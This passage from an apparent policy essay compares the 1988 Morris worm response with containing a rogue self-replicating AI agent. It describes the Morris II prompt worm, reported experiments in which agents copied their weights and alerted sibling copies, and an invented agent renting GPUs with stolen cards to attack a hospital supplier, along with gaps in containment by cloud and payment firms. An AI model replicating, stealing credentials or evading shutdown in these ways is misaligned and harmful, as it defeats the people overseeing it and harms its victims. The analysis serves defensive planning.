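| Model, hosted agent | The developer or the cloud company serving the model | Steal another customer's access, or switch to an open model |
| Model, dispersed agent | Nobody, once copies of the weights are in circulation | – |
| Computing power | Cloud companies, and owners of machines with graphics processors | Rent elsewhere, or break into more machines |
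| Accounts and credentials | Each service that issued them | Open or steal others |
| Payment | Banks, card companies and other payment services | Use stolen machines, which cost it nothing |

For a hosted agent, the model is a far better chokepoint than the mailbridges were in 1988. If the developer stops serving the model, every agent built on it stops, wherever its commands are running. But the developer has to know about the problem first, and OpenAI did not know for nine days.

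Whether this power is enough depends on what is spreading. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes Morris II, which its creators at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit named after the 1988 worm. Morris II is a piece of text that makes an AI model repeat it in its output, so an email assistant that reads the text can pass it on to the next assistant. The researchers demonstrated it only in a controlled environment. Only messages move between machines, and the models stay where they are.

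The researchers tested Morris II on ChatGPT, on Google's Gemini and on LLaVA, an open model. If it spread among assistants that used ChatGPT or Gemini, OpenAI and Google could probably end the outbreak by filtering out the worm's text or suspending the assistants. Neither company could do anything about assistants running LLaVA on their owners' computers.

Guan and colleagues say that providers' controls, even perfect ones, are "structurally irrelevant" to worms that carry their own model. Their experiment supports this, since the worm never contacted a provider. But they think a future worm could steal access to commercial models to extend its reach, and that providers could still prevent that.

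Sites that distribute open models can do less to stop an agent than providers can. In a minority of the runs that Air and colleagues describe, the agent downloaded the weights for its new copy from Hugging Face instead of sending them from the machine it was on. Hugging Face could have blocked those downloads by removing the file, but the agent would still have had the weights it was running on.

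This leaves computing power as the best chokepoint for a dispersed agent. Air and colleagues write that only a small fraction of the servers facing the Internet have suitable graphics processors, and a few cloud companies own many of them. But this chokepoint is weakening. One of the models in their tests needed two high-end processors, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, while two smaller models ran on one that cost $1 to $2. The smaller models can also run on the best consumer graphics cards. Once an agent can run on a home computer, the people trying to stop it will have to deal with home users, many of whom will know even less about their machines than the part-time managers of 1988 did.

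Accounts and credentials are the easiest of an agent's needs to take away, because the service that issued them can revoke them on its own, without knowing who is using them. Hugging Face ended the attack this way. But each service can revoke only the credentials it issued, and agents that lose one password may already have others.

### An invented case

This invented case shows how many people would have to act. An agent built on an open model runs on 40 machines with graphics processors. It rents them from six cloud companies in five countries, through a dozen accounts, and pays with stolen cards issued by two banks. The machines rent for $1 to $2 an hour each, or roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a day in total. The agent breaks into a firm that supplies hospitals. The firm notices the attack and traces it to nine machines at two of the six companies.

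The supplier can protect itself much as sites did in 1988, by disconnecting and cancelling its passwords, and it needs nobody's permission. Stopping the agent is harder. The supplier first has to persuade the two companies it knows about to shut down the nine machines and search their records. Those records show connections to machines at three more companies, whose records lead to the sixth. This takes three rounds of calls, and each later round has to wait until a company in the previous one has searched its records. The two banks also have to cancel the cards. The supplier therefore needs eight companies to act, and if any cloud company refuses to do so without a legal order, it also needs the authorities in up to five countries.

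The delays measured in 1988 suggest how long this could take.

| Delay in 1988 | Length | Three rounds at this pace |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy headquarters passes Livermore's news to Los Alamos | 3.5 hours | 10.5 hours |
| Defense Communications Agency closes the mailbridges after Stoll's alert | 6.5 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Spafford's copy of the first fix reaches Maryland | Almost 13 hours | 38 hours |
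| Sudduth's warning reaches MIT | 50 hours | Just over 6 days |

The agent would keep spreading in the meantime, but the two experiments suggest very different speeds. In 19.5 hours, a worm moving at the average pace of the 33-machine test would add about three machines. A chain like the one from Canada to India would add about 22, even if only the newest copy ever attacked. The slower pace is probably more realistic for break-ins, because the worm in that test had to find its own targets. But an agent with working payment cards could rent another machine in minutes without breaking in, so the banks should be among the first the supplier tells.

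People had to clean thousands of machines in 1988, whereas only eight cloud companies would have to act against the agent, and their staff can shut down a machine remotely. But the worm made computers unusable, so everyone who had it wanted to be rid of it. To the cloud companies, the agent is a paying customer, at least until its payment cards fail, and its large file transfers look like those of any other AI business. They would have to trust a stranger who told them something was wrong, much as the readers of Andy Sudduth's anonymous warning did.

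Partial success would also help much less against an AI agent. In 1988 each site that closed all the worm's routes stayed clean, whatever its neighbours did. If five cloud companies act against the agent and the sixth does not, the agent still has its model and can rent new machines. If each company has a 90% chance of acting within a day, independently of the others, the chance that all six do is only 53%.

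It would help if the six companies acted at the same moment, since copies that survived the first shutdown might notice it and alert the rest, as one of the agents at Hugging Face did. But waiting until all six are ready gives the agent more time, and the supplier has no authority to set the time. If the agent had broken into its machines instead of renting them, there could be up to 40 owners to reach, and the banks could do nothing.

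### Proposals for an organised response

Several groups have tried to plan for an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing such an escape and very little about what to do after one. His framework divides the work into response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions beforehand). The division is sensible, but in the invented case the hard part of containment is reaching eight companies by phone.

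Somani and colleagues point out that AI companies have no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. OpenAI's staff had this problem in June 2026, when they understood much of what the agents were doing and let the test continue. RAND's researchers recommend that developers write procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly. They also want governments to track computing resources and consider making incident reports compulsory. Tracking could be especially useful against a dispersed agent, because a record of who rents large numbers of graphics processors might replace the second and third rounds of calls. Such a record would also include many innocent customers and miss stolen machines.

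A duty to report incidents would have spread news of the Hugging Face attack sooner only if it had applied to victims as well as developers, because OpenAI could not report an attack it did not know about. Such a duty also needs a definition of what to report. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that "loss of control" appears in California's Senate Bill 53, a bill before the US Senate and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but policymakers have no shared understanding of the term. People in 1988 argued over whether Morris's program was a worm or a virus, but this did not delay anyone, because no law required them to settle the question before telephoning others.

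China has gone further than most countries in planning for AI incidents as emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. The guide's title refers to services, which have an operator to carry out the instructions, but a dispersed agent has no operator.

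CERT had no authority over anyone, but it gave people a number to call at night, and it could be a model for a similar team for AI agents. That team would need experts on models and contacts at the main cloud and payment companies in many countries. The companies would have to agree beforehand what evidence they would accept from one another. In the invented case, all six cloud companies could then search their records after a single call, so one round would replace three. That would save 13 hours at the Defense Communications Agency's 1988 pace. William Scherlis's objection to a single emergency team in 1988 would apply even more strongly to AI agents, since companies in rival countries are unlikely to trust one team. Several national teams that know each other seem more realistic.

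Governments have also rehearsed the worst case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Exercises for senior officials are useful, but the people who would take the supplier's first call need the practice most, because in 1988 the officials mostly met after the worm was gone.

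If everything else failed, governments might consider measures against the network itself. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three that a state could in principle carry out quickly and alone: a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, a shutdown of the global Internet, and specialised AI systems sent against the rogue one. An Internet shutdown would be the mailbridge closure on a global scale. It would separate the agent's copies from one another, but each would still have its model and a machine to run on, and the people trying to remove them would lose their main way of exchanging instructions.
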